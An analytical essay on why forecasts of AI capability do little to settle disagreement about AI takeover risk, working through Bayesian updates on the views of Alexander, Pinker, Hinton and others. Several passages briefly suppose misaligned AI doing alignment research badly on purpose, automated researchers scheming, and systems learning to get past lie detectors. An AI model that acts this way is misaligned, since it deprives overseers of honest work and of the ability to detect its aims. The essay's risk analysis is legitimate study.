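Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected AI to reach that level in 2035, and the specialists had expected it in 2030. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on a newer panel is substantially underestimating progress.

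The *AI 2027* team, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that progress on their quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months. Since the typical expert underestimated the pace, both sides can claim that events have vindicated them.

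In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) points out that in November, 2027, the year in the scenario's title, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that the median forecasts behind the scenario were later. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2027, that would be weak evidence against a view like Alexander's, which gives it only a 25% chance of arriving by then. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Suppose a reader is evenly split between his view and a rival one that gives AGI a 1% chance by 2027. If it hasn't arrived, the likelihood ratio is 75% / 99% ≈ 0.76, and the reader's confidence in Alexander's view should fall from 50% to 43%. If it has arrived, the ratio is 25% / 1% = 25, and their confidence should rise to 96%.

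### Why better capability forecasts settle so little

Someone who correctly predicts how capable AI becomes has been right about the early steps of a takeover scenario. Sceptics and worried people often agree about those already. In the 2023 study both groups thought powerful AI was very likely by 2100, at 90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant. If existential catastrophe from AI requires powerful AI, then learning for certain that it will arrive should move them only to

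0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13% and 20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%.

An unexpectedly early arrival could move them further, because it leaves more years before the deadline for something to go wrong. But even a perfect forecast of AI progress would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. Mounk notes that Kaplan has argued we may already have something like AGI, which means Kaplan rates AI abilities more highly than many people who expect a takeover.

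In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the claim as unverified and reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, responded by warning that superintelligence was arriving and humans could lose control of it. A correct proof would be strong evidence about what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about what AI systems want or whether people could stop them.

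Alexander's dates for AGI are separate from his estimate of a 20% chance that the first AI systems past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. He would raise that estimate to 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. AI could reach every milestone on his schedule without showing which figure was better.

Progress in AI research could even count in favour of safety. Alexander hopes that AI systems will be able to solve alignment before any of them can take over, because millions of copies working at the level of the best human researchers might manage it. But he acknowledges that alignment may be harder for AI than other research, since it involves philosophy and has fewer clear right answers to train on, or that a misaligned system might do the work badly on purpose. Two people who see AI start to run its own experiments could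 therefore change their estimates of takeover in opposite directions, depending on whether they expect AI to become able to solve alignment or to take over first.

### People who changed their minds

Amodei became more worried in 2026. Noahpinion reports that he said he wanted to slow the whole industry down because of the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI improving itself without human help. He announced a change in policy but gave no new probability, so nobody can work out what likelihood ratio he assigned to the attack.

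In October, the worried blogger thezvi became more optimistic about one part of the problem after researchers claimed that the individual neurons in a neural network are easier to interpret than people had thought. In *AI #191*, he considered the initial reactions overblown but called the claim excellent news that made his estimate of the difficulty "substantially lower". If the claim holds up, it affects how often developers will catch a fault before it matters.

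Hanania says in *pinker on alignment and intelligence* that talking to Pinker and Robin Hanson shifted his views quite a bit. He already knew both personally and calls them two of the smartest "anti-doomers" alive. Someone who knew Yudkowsky and Soares instead might have shifted just as far in the other direction, so Hanania's shift is weaker evidence than the arguments his friends gave him.

Published figures can make it look as if someone has changed their mind when they haven't. Pinker cites two of Alexander's estimates, one in three and one in five. The higher one is from 2023 and the lower one from June 2026. If both answered the same question, his odds fell from 1 to 2 to 1 to 4, as if he had seen evidence twice as likely in a world where humanity survives. But the 2026 figure covers only AI that wants to eliminate humanity. He gave a further 30% chance that, if this doesn't happen,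 something else will permanently curtail human potential, such as a dictatorship with an obedient AI or a war on the way to superintelligence. Together these make

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%,

which is higher than his 2023 estimate, not lower.

Hinton's figures are even harder to read as updates. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and that he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50%. Going from 10% to 50% on evidence would take a likelihood ratio of nine. He was more likely answering two questions, one about what to tell a government and the other about his own opinion.

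### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, after Pinker criticised people who fear extinction from AI. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He thinks formal debates reward point-scoring, and suggested that bets should be on verifiable predictions rather than an audience vote. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that consumes human bodies as raw material.

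In the letter, Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, which relays a report by The Decoder. Both admissions should raise his probability of takeover, since more capable models make dangerous systems more feasible and reckless companies are less likely to correct those systems' faults. He may well have raised it, but he calls such estimates "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*), so readers have no before-and-after figures to compare.

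Alexander replied soon afterwards, starting with Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander pointed out that Pinker had doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI models would get much smarter. In 2023, Pinker noted that they couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Each time, the next generation improved. Alexander also cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on very different tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their abilities are largely unrelated.

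Three mistaken doubts in a row about AI progress are good evidence against a fourth. If one view gave each new generation a 90% chance of clear improvement and another gave it 50%, three improvements would favour the first by 1.8³ ≈ 5.8 to 1. But this record bears on only one of Pinker's objections. A system can score well on every test and still need slow experiments to design a weapon. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him complaining of "a chain of abstract reasoning" that adds one dubious assumption after another. The improvements support one of those assumptions. Pinker's other main objection is that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and better test scores don't answer it.

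They agree about more than the tone suggests. In Robbins's satirical account, both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Another break-in like the one in July would do little to settle their argument, because both already expect agents to cause trouble.

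The bets that Pinker prefers would have to be on a question where his predictions and Alexander's differ. In the future Alexander considers most likely, automated researchers sometimes seem to scheme, and lie detectors keep improving while AI systems learn to get past them. If a desire for power is as separate from intelligence as Pinker believes, more capable systems shouldn't develop hidden aims of that kind unless someone trains them to. A bet on whether independent testers find such aims, with the test and the deadline agreed in advance, could lead at least one of them to change his view long before anyone learns whether a takeover is coming.
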